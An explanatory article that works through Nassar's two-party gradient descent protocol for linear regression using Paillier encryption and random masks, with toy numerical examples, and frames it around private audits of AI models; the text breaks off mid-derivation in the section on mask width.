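# Secure two-party gradient descent with additively homomorphic encryption, and its use for private tests of AI models

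## Two parties with secrets, and the tools for computing on them

Secure two-party computation is a branch of cryptography for two parties who each hold secret data and want a result that depends on both sets of data. Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 as a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. The subject stayed mostly theoretical for about twenty years. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) estimates that protocols have become more than a hundred thousand times faster since the first notable general-purpose system in 2004. People have used them for a Danish sugar beet auction and a study of wages in Boston.

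Outside tests of AI models run into a version of the same problem. The developer holds the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The auditor, an outside body that tests the model, holds the test questions. Weights are very expensive to develop and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, because a model can then score well by having seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

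In an ordinary test, either the auditor reveals its questions or the developer hands over its weights. If the auditor sends its questions through the developer's API (the interface through which outside programs query the model), the developer receives them in plain text. The developer can promise not to log them, but the auditor has to take that on trust, and the questions could accidentally leak into a later training run. If the auditor asks for the weights and runs the test on its own machines, the developer carries the risk instead. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. Most of them work at Google or at OpenMined, which makes the software for the hardware-based remedy they piloted in 2026, so they have an interest in the problem, but their description of it is hard to dispute. The problem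 disappears only for models with published weights, which the auditor can download.

If the developer and the auditor both completely trusted a third person, the developer could hand over the weights and the auditor the questions. The third person would run the test, report the agreed result, such as a score, and forget the rest. Secure computation tries to get the same effect using only messages between the two parties. General methods exist for any function that a fixed circuit can express, but Evans and colleagues point out that a protocol built for one particular function can be much more efficient. Nassar's *A Practical Scheme for Two-Party Private Linear Least Squares* (2019) presents one such protocol, which fits a linear regression to two parties' joined data. A linear regression is very different from a language model, but the protocol needs only a few tools and is small enough to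 follow number by number.

### Least squares and gradient descent

Take a table $X$ with $m$ rows, one for each data item, and $n$ columns, one for each feature, together with a list $Y$ of the $m$ values to predict. A linear model is a list $\theta$ of $n$ weights, and its predictions are $X\theta$. Least squares looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the loss

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X\theta - Y\rVert^2,$$

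which is half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

$$X^T X\theta - X^T Y.$$

Here $X^T$ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. The matrix $X^T X$, known as the Gram matrix, has $n$ rows and $n$ columns however long the table is. Each entry is found by multiplying two columns of $X$ item by item and adding up the products. For a table with a million rows and ten features, $X^T X$ has a hundred entries and $X^T Y$ has ten, and the gradient depends on the data only through these numbers.

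At the minimum the gradient is zero, so in principle one can solve for $\theta$ directly, as $(X^T X)^{-1}X^T Y$. Nassar rejects that route because inverting a matrix under encryption costs too much, and uses gradient descent: start from a guess $\theta_0$ and repeat

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \frac{\alpha}{m}\left(X^T X\theta_i - X^T Y\right).$$

The number $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

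For an example with one feature and three rows, let $X$ be (1, 2, 3) and $Y$ be (2, 4, 7). Then $X^T X$ is 14, $X^T Y$ is 31, and the best weight is 31/14, about 2.214. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.2$, the first step gives 2.067 and the second gives 2.204. Each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 14\alpha/3$, which is about 0.07. With $\alpha = 0.5$ that factor becomes −1.33 and the guesses diverge. Nassar gives a range between 0 and 1 for the learning rate, but the rate also has to be small enough for the data.

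The update is convenient for cryptography because it consists of additions and multiplications, with no comparisons and no division by a secret number. It is also easy to split between two parties when one holds some of the rows and the other holds the rest, because each can compute a Gram matrix from its own rows, and the sum of the two is the Gram matrix of the whole table.

### Encryption that can add

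Additively homomorphic encryption lets anyone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known numbers, without the decryption key. Nassar's protocol relies on the scheme Paillier proposed in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (1999).

The owner of the key picks two large random primes $p$ and $q$ of the same length in bits and publishes their product $N = pq$. That is the public key. The private key is $\lambda$, the least common multiple of $p-1$ and $q-1$, which is easy to compute for anyone who knows the two primes. To encrypt a number $a$ between 0 and $N-1$, the sender picks a fresh random $r$ that shares no factor with $N$ and computes

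$$c = (1+N)^a \cdot r^N \bmod N^2,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. (Paillier allows other bases than $1+N$, but this one is common and makes the arithmetic easy.) To decrypt, the owner raises $c$ to the power $\lambda$. The random part drops out, because $r^{N\lambda}$ leaves the remainder 1 for every permitted $r$, and what remains is $1 + a\lambda N$. Subtracting 1, dividing by $N$ and multiplying by the inverse of $\lambda$ modulo $N$ gives back $a$. The condition on the lengths of the primes is there to make sure that this inverse exists.

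Without the random factor, the number 4 would always encrypt to the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper could encrypt every likely value and compare. The random factor makes even checking whether a ciphertext encrypts zero equivalent to deciding whether it is an $N$-th power modulo $N^2$, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that without the factors of $N$. Paillier proved that the scheme reveals no partial information about its messages if and only if this problem is hard.

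Write $E(a)$ for any encryption of $a$. Two rules follow from the way exponents combine:

- $E(a)\cdot E(b) \bmod N^2$ decrypts to $a + b \bmod N$;
- $E(a)^k \bmod N^2$ decrypts to $ka \bmod N$.

So multiplying ciphertexts adds the numbers inside, and raising a ciphertext to a known power multiplies the number inside.

As a small example, take the primes 5 and 7, so that $N = 35$, $N^2 = 1225$ and $\lambda = 12$. The inverse of 12 modulo 35 is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36. Encrypting 4 with $r = 2$ gives 141 × 2³⁵ mod 1225, which is 88, while encrypting 4 with $r = 3$ gives 1062. Encrypting 9 with $r = 3$ gives 712. The product of the ciphertexts 88 and 712 is 181 modulo 1225. To decrypt 181, we raise it to the twelfth power modulo 1225, which gives 561, then subtract 1 and divide by 35 to get 16. Multiplying 16 by the inverse, 3, gives 48, which is 13 modulo 35, the sum of 4 and 9. Raising a ciphertext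 to a power multiplies the plaintext by that power, so 88³ mod 1225, which is 372, decrypts to 4 × 3 = 12. The result is always reduced modulo 35, so 712⁴ decrypts to 1 instead of 9 × 4 = 36.

Real keys are large enough that wrapping can be avoided with a little care. *The Paillier Cryptosystem with Applications to Threshold ECDSA* (2023), a guide to the scheme from the security firm NCC Group, recommends a modulus of at least 3072 bits, or about 925 decimal digits. Ciphertexts are remainders modulo $N^2$, so they take twice as much space as the modulus. At that key size, every encrypted number, even a 4, takes up 768 bytes.

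The two rules do not let anyone multiply two encrypted numbers together. The second rule needs an unencrypted multiplier: raising 88 to the power 712 multiplies the hidden 4 by 712, not by the 9 that 712 encrypts. Anyone can use the rules to compute sums of hidden numbers with known coefficients, but nobody knows how to do more without the private key. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, supports both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers, and therefore any computation. In 2018 Evans and colleagues wrote that the best implementations were thousands of times slower than secure two-party protocols in typical settings, though they noted that the comparison depends on the relative price of computing and bandwidth. A protocol that uses Paillier's less computationally demanding scheme must ensure that, in every product, some party holds one of the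 two factors unencrypted.

### Masks and additive shares

Often one party should not see the true value, so the other party first adds to it a random number, called a mask.

Adding a mask $R$ to a value $x$ modulo $N$ hides $x$ perfectly if $R$ is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $N-1$. The other party sees $s = x + R \bmod N$. For each possible $x$, exactly one mask produces this $s$, namely $(s - x) \bmod N$, and each mask has probability $1/N$. The sum $s$ is therefore equally likely for every value of $x$, so seeing it reveals nothing about $x$. *SoK*, a survey of secure computation protocols by De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), calls this information-theoretic security, which holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Paillier's encryption offers only computational security, because anyone who managed to factor $N$ could read every message.

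This argument holds only if the mask is drawn from the whole range and used once. If two values share a mask, subtracting one masked value from the other reveals the difference between the original values. If the mask is an ordinary integer from a shorter range, sums near either end of their possible range leak information about the value. For example, if the value lies between 0 and 9 and the mask between 0 and 99, a sum of 0 reveals that the value is 0.

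Additive shares are the same idea put to a different use. Instead of removing the mask later, the parties leave the value split, with one of them holding $x - R$ and the other holding $R$. Each share looks random alone, and together they sum to $x$. If the parties hold shares of $x$ and of $y$, each adds its own two numbers and they have shares of $x + y$ without exchanging a word. Multiplication is harder. Writing the two values as sums of shares,

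$$(x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2) = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2,$$

each party can compute one of the outer terms at home, but in the two middle terms the factors belong to different people.

Paillier's scheme handles such a term in a single exchange, which NCC Group describes as a component of protocols for joint digital signatures. Suppose the developer holds 4, the auditor holds 3, and the developer owns the toy key from above. The developer sends 88, an encryption of 4. The auditor cubes it to get 372, an encryption of 12, then picks a mask, say 20, and encrypts it with fresh randomness as 368. The auditor multiplies the two ciphertexts to get 921, which the developer decrypts to 32, or 12 + 20. The auditor keeps −20, which is 15 modulo 35. Since 32 + 15 = 47, which is 12 modulo 35, the parties now hold additive shares of 4 × 3, and neither has seen the other's factor or the product.

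The fresh randomness in the encryption of 20 keeps the auditor's 3 secret. The developer can use the private key to recover the random part of a ciphertext as well as the message. If the auditor had added the 20 without a new random factor, the random part of the reply would have been 8. The developer, who had chosen 2 as the original random number, would have recognised 8 as 2³ and learned the auditor's 3 despite the mask. The general remedy, which Paillier calls self-blinding, is to multiply a ciphertext by a new $r^N$, which changes its random part but not its message.

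### What "secure" means

It is surprisingly awkward to say precisely that a party "learns nothing" from a protocol, since the party may know a good deal beforehand. The standard definition gets around this by comparison with the trusted third person. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, sets it out as follows. A party's view consists of its own input, its random choices and the messages it received. The protocol is private if an efficient program, the simulator, can take only that party's input and output and produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell from a real one. A party that could have written the whole transcript itself, from what it was entitled to know, has learned nothing from the transcript. For a first party with input $x$ and a second with input $y$, where the first is to receive $f_1(x,y)$, the condition reads

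$$S_1\big(x, f_1(x,y)\big) \approx \mathrm{view}_1(x,y)$$

for all inputs, and likewise for the second party. Where the outputs are themselves random, as shares are, the comparison has to cover the view and both outputs together.

The multiplication of 4 and 3 passes this test. The developer's output is the share 32, so a simulator can imitate the auditor's reply with a fresh encryption of 32, which has exactly the same distribution as the real reply. The simulator for the auditor's side is not given the 4, so it encrypts 0 instead. Distinguishing that ciphertext from an encryption of 4 would require breaking Paillier's encryption.

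The simulator is given the output, so the definition doesn't protect against what the output reveals. If the two parties open their shares and the developer learns that the product is 12, the developer can divide by its own number, 4, to get the auditor's number. The protocol still meets the definition of security. Deciding which results are safe to release is a separate task that comes before the cryptography.

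The definition in this form also assumes semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Nassar makes this assumption. A malicious party may send anything. In the multiplication, a malicious auditor could raise the ciphertext to the fifth power and pass off the result as the cube, and the developer would never know, because Paillier ciphertexts don't reveal tampering. Lindell considers the semi-honest model very weak. There are natural protocols that a party can break completely just by choosing its "random" numbers in a non-random way. The model also makes some problems trivial that are hard in practice. For example, a semi-honest party can commit to a value by simply remembering it.

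Semi-honest security only partly suits an audit. One reason to bring in an outside tester is that the developer's word is not enough, and a security proof that assumes the developer's good conduct does not address that reason. But according to Lindell, semi-honest security does protect against inadvertent leaks, which include test questions accidentally ending up in training data.

Protocols against malicious parties need extra tools, and the main ones listed by De Viti and colleagues include commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Commitments are short published values that fix a secret without revealing it. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement about secret data is true and reveal nothing else about the data. In the signature protocols that NCC Group describes, both messages of the multiplication include a proof that the hidden numbers lie in the right range. These tools take time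 and bandwidth. Even with them, no general method can guarantee that everyone receives the result when half or more of the parties may cheat, which in a two-party protocol means just one. A developer who dislikes the way a test is going can therefore always quit before it finishes.

### Messages and round trips

A protocol's speed depends on how much the parties compute, how much data they send, and how many round trips they make. A round trip is one message in each direction. Several messages in a row in the same direction count as one, because the sender does not have to wait for a reply between them. The multiplication above takes one round trip. A hundred independent multiplications also take one, because their ciphertexts can be sent together, but they require sending a hundred times as much data. Which of the three factors matters most depends on the network. De Viti and colleagues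 found that limiting the capacity of the link can change which protocol finishes first.

Gradient descent steps cannot be bundled that way, because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, a thousand steps with two round trips each add 200 seconds of waiting, however fast the computers are. Nassar reports "two rounds" and five messages per step for the regression protocol. These counts agree if two of the five messages are sent back to back in the same direction.

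## The linear regression protocol, message by message

Nassar calls the two parties Bob and Alice. They hold different rows of one table, with the same columns in the same order. Bob has the features $X_1$ and the values to predict $Y_1$, and Alice has $X_2$ and $Y_2$. They want to find the weights $\theta$ that best fit all the rows together, without showing each other any rows. Both parties hold training data and there is no model until the protocol ends, so neither is a developer or an auditor yet.

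### What each party can do alone

The Gram matrices that Bob and Alice compute from their own rows add up to that of the whole table, because each product that goes into an entry comes from a single row. The same goes for $X^TY$. Writing $G$ for the Gram matrix and $h$ for $X^TY$, we have

$$G = G_1 + G_2, \qquad h = h_1 + h_2,$$

where Bob computes $G_1$ and $h_1$ from his rows and Alice computes $G_2$ and $h_2$ from hers.

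Suppose there is one feature. Bob has two rows, with feature values 1 and 2 and target values 2 and 4. Alice has one row, with feature value 3 and target value 5. Bob's Gram value is 1 + 4 = 5 and his $h_1$ is 2 + 8 = 10. Alice's are 9 and 15. The totals are 14 and 25, so the exact coefficient is 25/14, or about 1.786.

Hall, Fienberg and Nardi (2011), in *Secure Multiple Linear Regression Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, call this stage trivial when the parties split the data by rows, because the local results are already additive shares of the full quantities. The stage takes much more work when each party holds some of the columns, because each entry of $G$ that pairs one of Bob's columns with one of Alice's requires a secure multiplication for every row. For a table with a million rows, each such entry requires a million secure multiplications.

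With the data split by rows, Bob and Alice could swap their subtotals and each solve for the weights on their own. Hall and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Karr and colleagues, that shares the full matrix $X^TX$ with everyone. It is fast and lets each party run its own checks on the fit, but it reveals more than the parties need to get the weights. In the example, Bob would subtract his 5 from the total of 14 and get 9. If he knew that Alice had only one row, he would know that its feature was 3 or −3.

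### The first step

Bob generates a Paillier key pair and gives Alice the public key. He encrypts every entry of $G_1$ and $h_1$ and sends her the ciphertexts, $n^2 + n$ of them for $n$ features. Because $G_1$ is symmetric, he could leave out the entries below its diagonal, which for ten features would reduce the number of ciphertexts from 110 to 65.

Bob encrypts under his own key because Alice could read his numbers if he used hers. Alice encrypts her subtotals under Bob's public key too, then multiplies her ciphertexts by his, which adds the numbers inside. She now holds the encrypted totals $E_B(G)$ and $E_B(h)$, where $E_B$ is encryption under Bob's key and the totals in the example are 14 and 25. Alice can't decrypt them. Bob could, so he must never get them, because he could subtract his own subtotals and learn Alice's.

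Both parties know the starting guess $\theta_0$, so Alice can work out the gradient $G\theta_0 - h$ under encryption. Entry $j$ of the product $G\theta_0$ is a sum of hidden numbers with known coefficients, and she gets it as

$$\prod_k E_B(G_{jk})^{\theta_{0,k}} \bmod N^2.$$

To subtract $h$, she inverts its ciphertexts modulo $N^2$, which flips the sign of the encrypted numbers. With the earlier toy key, where 88 encrypts 4, the inverse of 88 modulo 1225 is 877, and 877 decrypts to 31, which is −4 modulo 35. In a real run, the parties must first scale fractions up to integers and must draw masks from a far wider range than the small numbers used here.

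In the example $\theta_0$ is 0, so the gradient is −25. If Alice sent Bob the encrypted gradient as it stands, he would decrypt −25, see that $h$ is 25, and subtract his own 10 to get Alice's 15. So she first adds a mask $A_0$, a list of $n$ random numbers that she encrypts under Bob's key. The fresh encryption also gives the ciphertext a new random part. Alice picks 40, and Bob decrypts −25 + 40 = 15. (It is a coincidence that this equals Alice's $h_2$.)

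Bob updates the weights with this masked gradient. Let $\gamma$ stand for the factor $\alpha/m$, which is 0.05 in the example. He computes

$$\theta_0 - \gamma(G\theta_0 - h + A_0) = \theta_1 - \gamma A_0,$$

or 0 − 0.05 × 15 = −0.75. The true $\theta_1$ is 1.25, and Alice's mask has shifted it by 0.05 × 40 = 2. Bob can't undo the shift, because he doesn't know the mask.

Bob can't send Alice −0.75 either, because she could remove her own mask. She would add 2, find that the weight had moved from 0 to 1.25, and divide by the step factor to get the gradient, −25. From that she could work out Bob's $h_1$, just as he could have worked out her $h_2$. Bob therefore adds his own mask, $B_1$, before he sends the result. With $B_1 = 7$, he sends 6.25. Alice adds 2 and gets 8.25, which is $\theta_1 + 7$.

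Alice now holds $\theta_1 + B_1$ and Bob holds $-B_1$, so they have additive shares of the new weights. Bob also keeps the −0.75, which he will need for his next update.

### Bob's mask comes back multiplied

For the second step Alice needs an encryption of $G\theta_1$. She has $G$ only in encrypted form, and Paillier's scheme lets her multiply a hidden number only by one that she knows. An encryption of $\theta_1$ would be no use to her. What she has in the clear is $\theta_1 + B_1$, so she multiplies by that and gets

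$$G(\theta_1 + B_1) = G\theta_1 + GB_1.$$

Bob's mask is now multiplied by the whole Gram matrix. In the example, 14 × 8.25 is 115.5, and the mask accounts for 98 of that. Alice subtracts $h$, which is 25, adds a new mask $A_1$ of 10, and sends Bob an encryption of 115.5 − 25 + 10 = 100.5.

Bob decrypts it. He has to get rid of $GB_1$ before he can use the gradient, because an update computed from a gradient that is off by 98 would be worthless. Part of this he can do alone. The unwanted term splits into

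$$GB_1 = G_1B_1 + G_2B_1,$$

and he knows both factors of $G_1B_1$, which is 5 × 7 = 35. Subtracting it leaves 65.5. That number consists of the true gradient, 14 × 1.25 − 25 = −7.5, plus Alice's mask of 10, plus 63. The 63 is $G_2B_1$, the product of Alice's 9 and Bob's 7, and neither party can compute it alone without learning the other's number. It is the same difficulty as with the middle terms in a product of shares.

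### The sub-protocol that removes Alice's part

Nassar removes the remaining term with a sub-protocol in which Alice decrypts, so it runs under her key. The three messages below are reconstructed from what Bob holds before and after the sub-protocol and from Nassar's counts of messages and operations.

1. Alice sends $E_A(G_2)$, her Gram matrix encrypted under her own key. In the example this is an encryption of 9.
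2. Bob multiplies it by his mask $B_1$ under encryption, adds a new random mask $S$, and sends back $E_A(G_2B_1 + S)$. With $S = 20$, this is an encryption of 63 + 20 = 83.
3. Alice decrypts 83, adds a new mask $A_1'$ of 4, and sends Bob the sum, 87, unencrypted.

Bob subtracts his 20 and gets 67, which is $G_2B_1 + A_1'$. Subtracting 67 from 65.5 leaves −1.5, which is the true gradient of −7.5 plus Alice's 10 minus her 4.

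Every mask is necessary. Without $S$, Alice would decrypt 63, divide it by her Gram value, 9, and learn that Bob's mask is 7. She could then subtract 7 from 8.25 to get $\theta_1$. Without $A_1'$, Bob would get 63 and could divide it by his mask, 7, to learn Alice's Gram value. Alice's two masks must also be independent. If she used 10 for both, they would cancel and Bob would see the true gradient.

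Exchanges of this shape are common. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, describe one that they call standard, for two parties who hold different columns of a table and fit a model that sorts items into two classes. The owner of the key sends encrypted numbers. The other party multiplies them by its own features, masks the sums and sends them back. The key owner decrypts them and returns the result, and the other party removes the mask. The main difference is that the key owner there adds no mask before returning the numbers, because the other party is supposed to learn its own part of the gradient exactly. (That turns out to give away more than one might hope.)

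Nassar's list of operations mostly agrees with the reconstruction. In the sub-protocol, he has Bob encrypt one list of $n$ numbers and add it to another, which fits the mask $S$, and has Alice decrypt one list, which fits the second message. But his list does not include the $n^2$ multiplications under encryption that Bob needs to form $G_2B_1$, or the $n^2$ encryptions that Alice needs for her first message. Either Nassar left these out of the count or his messages work somewhat differently. In both cases, the inputs, the output and the rest of the protocol are the same.

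### Finishing the second step

Bob now updates the value he kept from the first step. It was −0.75, and subtracting 0.05 × (−1.5) gives −0.675. In symbols,

$$(\theta_1 - \gamma A_0) - \gamma(G\theta_1 - h + A_1 - A_1') = \theta_2 - \gamma(A_0 + A_1 - A_1').$$

He adds a new mask $B_2$, say 3, and sends 2.325. Alice's masks so far sum to 40 + 10 − 4 = 46. She adds 0.05 × 46 = 2.3 to the number he sent and gets 4.625, which is $\theta_2 + 3$. So $\theta_2$ is 1.625. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same value, since a gradient of −7.5 moves the weight up by 0.375 from 1.25. The masks do not reduce accuracy, because each of them cancels.

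Alice has to keep a running total of her masks because the value Bob carries from step to step still contains the old ones. If she forgot the 40 from the first step, she would be off by 2 in every later step.

Bob needs a fresh mask at each step. If he had used 7 again, Alice could have computed 8.625. She could then have subtracted her earlier 8.25 and divided the difference, 0.375, by 0.05 to get the size of the true gradient.

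Each later step repeats the second one, with new masks. These are its five messages:

| Message | Direction | Contents | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Bob | $E_B\big(G(\theta_1 + B_1) - h + A_1\big)$ | encryption of 100.5 |
| 2 | Alice to Bob | $E_A(G_2)$ | encryption of 9 |
| 3 | Bob to Alice | $E_A(G_2B_1 + S)$ | encryption of 83 |
| 4 | Alice to Bob | $G_2B_1 + S + A_1'$ | 87 |
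| 5 | Bob to Alice | $\theta_2 - \gamma(A_0 + A_1 - A_1') + B_2$ | 2.325 |

### Five messages in two round trips

Alice can send the first two messages together, because the second does not depend on anything Bob does. Bob then sends the third, Alice sends the fourth, and Bob sends the fifth, which ends the step. This takes four transmissions, two in each direction, which are the two rounds that Nassar reports.

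Katz and Ostrovsky (2004), in *Round-Optimal Secure Two-Party Computation*, instead count each one-way transmission as a round, so by their convention a step takes four rounds. Comparisons between Nassar's protocol and others may be off by a factor of two if they mix the two conventions.

In the reconstruction, Alice's encrypted Gram matrix is the same at every step, so Bob could store it the first time, and each later step would need only four messages. This would send much less data, because the matrix has $n^2$ entries while each of the other messages has $n$. It wouldn't reduce waiting, because Alice would still have to send the first message.

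By the same algebra, the parties could also drop the sub-protocol and finish each step in one round trip. When Bob sends his masked weights, he can attach an encryption of his mask under his own key, $E_B(B_1)$. Alice knows $G_2$, so she can multiply the encrypted mask by it and subtract the result before she replies. In the example she would subtract 63, and Bob would decrypt 37.5 instead of 100.5. Subtracting his own 35 would leave him with 2.5, which is the true gradient of −7.5 plus Alice's mask of 10. Alice would need no key of her own and only one new mask per step. The only extra data she would see is a list of ciphertexts she can't read.

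The shortcut works because one party encrypts a value that depends on the weights and the other multiplies it by its own unencrypted data. *PrivFL* (2020), a design for fitting regressions to data on mobile phones, uses the same idea more directly. A server encrypts the current model and sends it to a user, who computes two shares of the gradient on the user's own data. Only the server has the private key. The exchange takes one round of communication and doesn't require sending an encrypted Gram matrix.

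Even at one round trip per step, the waiting time grows with the number of steps. General methods avoid this. Katz and Ostrovsky note that Yao's method, in which one party sends the whole computation as an encrypted circuit, takes four one-way transmissions for any function if both parties are semi-honest. Such a circuit could contain every step of the gradient descent, but it would also have to contain every multiplication, so the parties would have to send a large amount of data. Nassar's approach looks better when the network responds quickly and the number of steps is modest.

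Hall and colleagues took a third approach and inverted the Gram matrix, which Nassar avoids as too computationally demanding. They keep the matrix in additive shares and approximate its inverse by repeated multiplication and subtraction, so they never divide by a secret number. The method converges quadratically. Once the estimate is close, each repetition roughly doubles the number of correct digits, whereas each step of gradient descent shrinks the error only by a constant factor. But each repetition multiplies whole matrices that are secret from both parties, while a step of Nassar's protocol multiplies a matrix by a single vector. Hall and colleagues tested their method on census survey data with 51,016 cases and 22 features and judged it practical for problems of moderate size. Inversion is therefore feasible at least at that scale, and the choice between the two methods depends on how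 many steps gradient descent would need.

### Choosing the steps without seeing the data

Neither party sees the loss, the weights or the gradient, so they need to take some care in choosing the learning rate and when to stop. In ordinary gradient descent, they could watch the loss, lower the learning rate if it rose, and stop when it no longer fell.

In the example, each step multiplies the error by 0.3. The weights would diverge if $\gamma$ were above 2/14, but Bob and Alice don't know that the total is 14. With more features, the limit is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $G$, which is the largest factor by which $G$ stretches any list of weights. Hall and colleagues face a similar problem when they choose the starting point for their inversion. They use the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue of a Gram matrix, so any positive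 $\gamma$ below 2 divided by the trace is safe for gradient descent as well. Each party can compute a share of the trace locally, but if they reveal the trace to each other, each learns the other's contribution to it. With one feature, that contribution is the other party's entire Gram value. A cautious guess at an upper bound would reveal less but require more steps.

The parties also need $m$ only as part of $\gamma$, so they could agree on $\gamma$ alone. If they agree on $\alpha$ and $m$ separately, each can work out how many rows the other has.

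The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of steps in advance. Ten steps bring the example within about 0.00001 of 25/14. Stopping as soon as the weights settle would save time, but the number of steps would then reveal something about the data, as Hall and colleagues point out about the repetitions in their own method. They suggest testing for convergence only every few repetitions, so that the number reveals less. Such a test compares a shared secret value with a threshold, which is Yao's millionaires' problem again and needs its own protocol.

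### Revealing the weights

After the last step, $N$, Alice holds $\theta_N + B_N$ and Bob knows $B_N$. In Nassar's protocol, Bob then publishes the mask $B_N$. If the parties in the example stop after two steps, Bob announces 3, and Alice subtracts it from 4.625 to get 1.625. Bob could instead leave the mask out of his last message, which would give Alice the same information with one fewer message.

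Bob still needs the result. He holds −0.675, which is $\theta_2$ shifted by Alice's masks, so Alice can send him either $\theta_2$ itself or the running total of her masks, 46. From the total he computes −0.675 + 0.05 × 46 = 1.625. She must not send him the masks one by one, because he could subtract the first mask, 40, from the 15 he decrypted in that step to get the gradient, −25, and from that work out Alice's $h_2$, 15.

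This order gives Alice the weights first. If she then stopped answering, Bob would be left with −0.675 and no way to correct it. The protocol relies throughout on Alice being semi-honest, which means she would keep answering.

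## Precision, mask size and running time

### Encoding fractions as whole numbers

Paillier's scheme encrypts only whole numbers, while features and weights are usually fractions. Bob and Alice therefore agree on a scaling factor $s$, multiply each number by $10^s$ and round it. With $s = 4$, the weight 1.25 becomes 12,500. Rounding changes the original number by at most $10^{-s}/2$. They store a negative number $-a$ as $N - a$ and read anything above $N/2$ as negative.

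Nassar gives the features $s_1$ decimal places and the weights $s_2$. When two scaled numbers are multiplied, their decimal places add. The Gram matrix consists of products of two features, so it has $2s_1$ decimal places, and $G\theta$ has $2s_1 + s_2$. The other part of the gradient, $h$, needs the same number before Alice can subtract it, so the target values get $s_1 + s_2$.

With $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 4$, Alice's feature, 3, becomes 300, and her Gram value, 9, becomes 90,000. Multiplying the Gram value by the weight 12,500 gives 1,125,000,000, which is 11.25 with eight decimal digits. Her target value, 5, becomes 5,000,000. Multiplying it by 300 gives 1,500,000,000, which is her $h_2$ of 15, also with eight decimal digits.

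Without rounding, each step would add $2s_1$ digits. With seven digits for the features, a 925-digit modulus would be full after about sixty steps. Bob can prevent this because he decrypts the masked gradient. He multiplies it by $\gamma$ and rounds the result to $s_2$ digits, and Alice rounds her correction for the masks in the same way. The masks then cancel to within about one unit in the last digit. Alice and Bob must both use exact integer arithmetic, because a double-precision number holds only about 16 significant digits, and a mask 20 digits longer than the gradient would leave no digits for the gradient.

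Rounding the data also causes errors, which can build up over many rows. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Linear Regression on High-Dimensional Data* (Gascón, Schoppmann and colleagues, 2017) shows that when numbers no larger than $R$ are each rounded to a multiple of $\delta$, the error in a sum of $m$ of their products is at most $2mR\delta + m\delta^2$. For a million rows, values up to 1 and six decimal digits, the bound is about 2, in a sum that can be as large as a million. Bob and Alice can make the error smaller, because each computes a Gram matrix from unencrypted rows and can round only the finished totals.

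### Convergence and rounding

Nassar compared the weights from the encoded arithmetic with the exact solution, using the same scaling factor for features and weights. At 50,000 steps, extra digits made no difference because gradient descent had not converged. Beyond that, the error fell when Nassar increased the number of steps and digits together. At 200,000 steps with enough digits, the relative error was about $10^{-7}$. He reports consistent results on many real datasets.

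These two results are consistent, because an error that starts near 1 and shrinks by a constant factor each step to reach $10^{-7}$ after 200,000 steps would still be about 2% after 50,000.

The example in the previous section multiplied the error by 0.3 at each step and needed only about ten steps. Real data takes more steps because its Gram matrix has a larger condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. $\kappa$ is large when features nearly duplicate each other or come in very different units. With the best learning rate, each step multiplies the error by at most $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, so a run that needs 200,000 steps to reduce the error to $10^{-7}$ corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 25,000.

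Many datasets are much easier. Gascón and colleagues rescaled the columns of nine public datasets to the same mean and spread, and found condition numbers from 5.5 to 120,000, with six of the nine below 1,200. For their wine-quality data, $\kappa$ was 68, so gradient descent would take about 550 steps. Their parties held whole columns, so each could rescale its own data alone. Bob and Alice each hold only some of the rows, so they would have to agree on rough scales in advance or securely compute the scales of their combined data.

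### How wide a mask must be

Nassar calls the masks "one-time random pads". A strict one-time pad is uniform over the whole range from 0 to $N-1$ and hides the value perfectly. Nassar asks for "a securely generated random number" but does not state its range or distribution. He treats the masks as real numbers and encodes them like the data, but a random real number cannot be uniform over an unlimited range.

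Masks that cover the whole range can cause errors when Bob multiplies the masked gradient by a fraction, because the sum of the gradient and the mask may wrap around the modulus. Addition and multiplication by whole numbers still work after the sum wraps. Suppose the modulus is 1,000, the gradient is 30 and Alice's mask is 980. The sum, 1,010, wraps around to 10. Bob multiplies this by 0.05 and gets 0.5. Alice then subtracts 0.05 × 980 = 49 and gets −48.5 instead of 1.5, an error of 0.05 times the modulus.

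With a real key this would almost never happen. The sum wraps only if the mask's distance from the end of the range is less than the size of the gradient. For a 30-digit gradient and a 925-digit modulus, the chance of that is about $10^{-895}$. Mohassel and Zhang (2017) use a similar argument in *SecureML*. Each party drops the last digits of its own additive share, and they prove that the result is off by at most one unit except with a small probability. Failure is more likely in their system because they work modulo $2^{64}$, a much smaller range. They put the chance of any such failure in a typical training run at about $2^{-12}$, or one in 4,000.

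Alice can rule out a wrap completely by drawing her masks from a shorter range. The hiding is then statistical, which means that the masked value reveals a little, but too little to be useful if the mask is wide enough. Suppose the mask is equally likely to be any of $M$ consecutive whole numbers. The masked value of $x$ is then spread evenly over $M$ consecutive numbers, and so is that of another value $x'$, but shifted by $|x - x'|$. The two ranges overlap except for $|x - x'|$ numbers at each end, and only a number from one of those ends gives anything away. An observer's advantage in telling $x$ from $x'$ is therefore

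$$\frac{|x - x'|}{M}.$$

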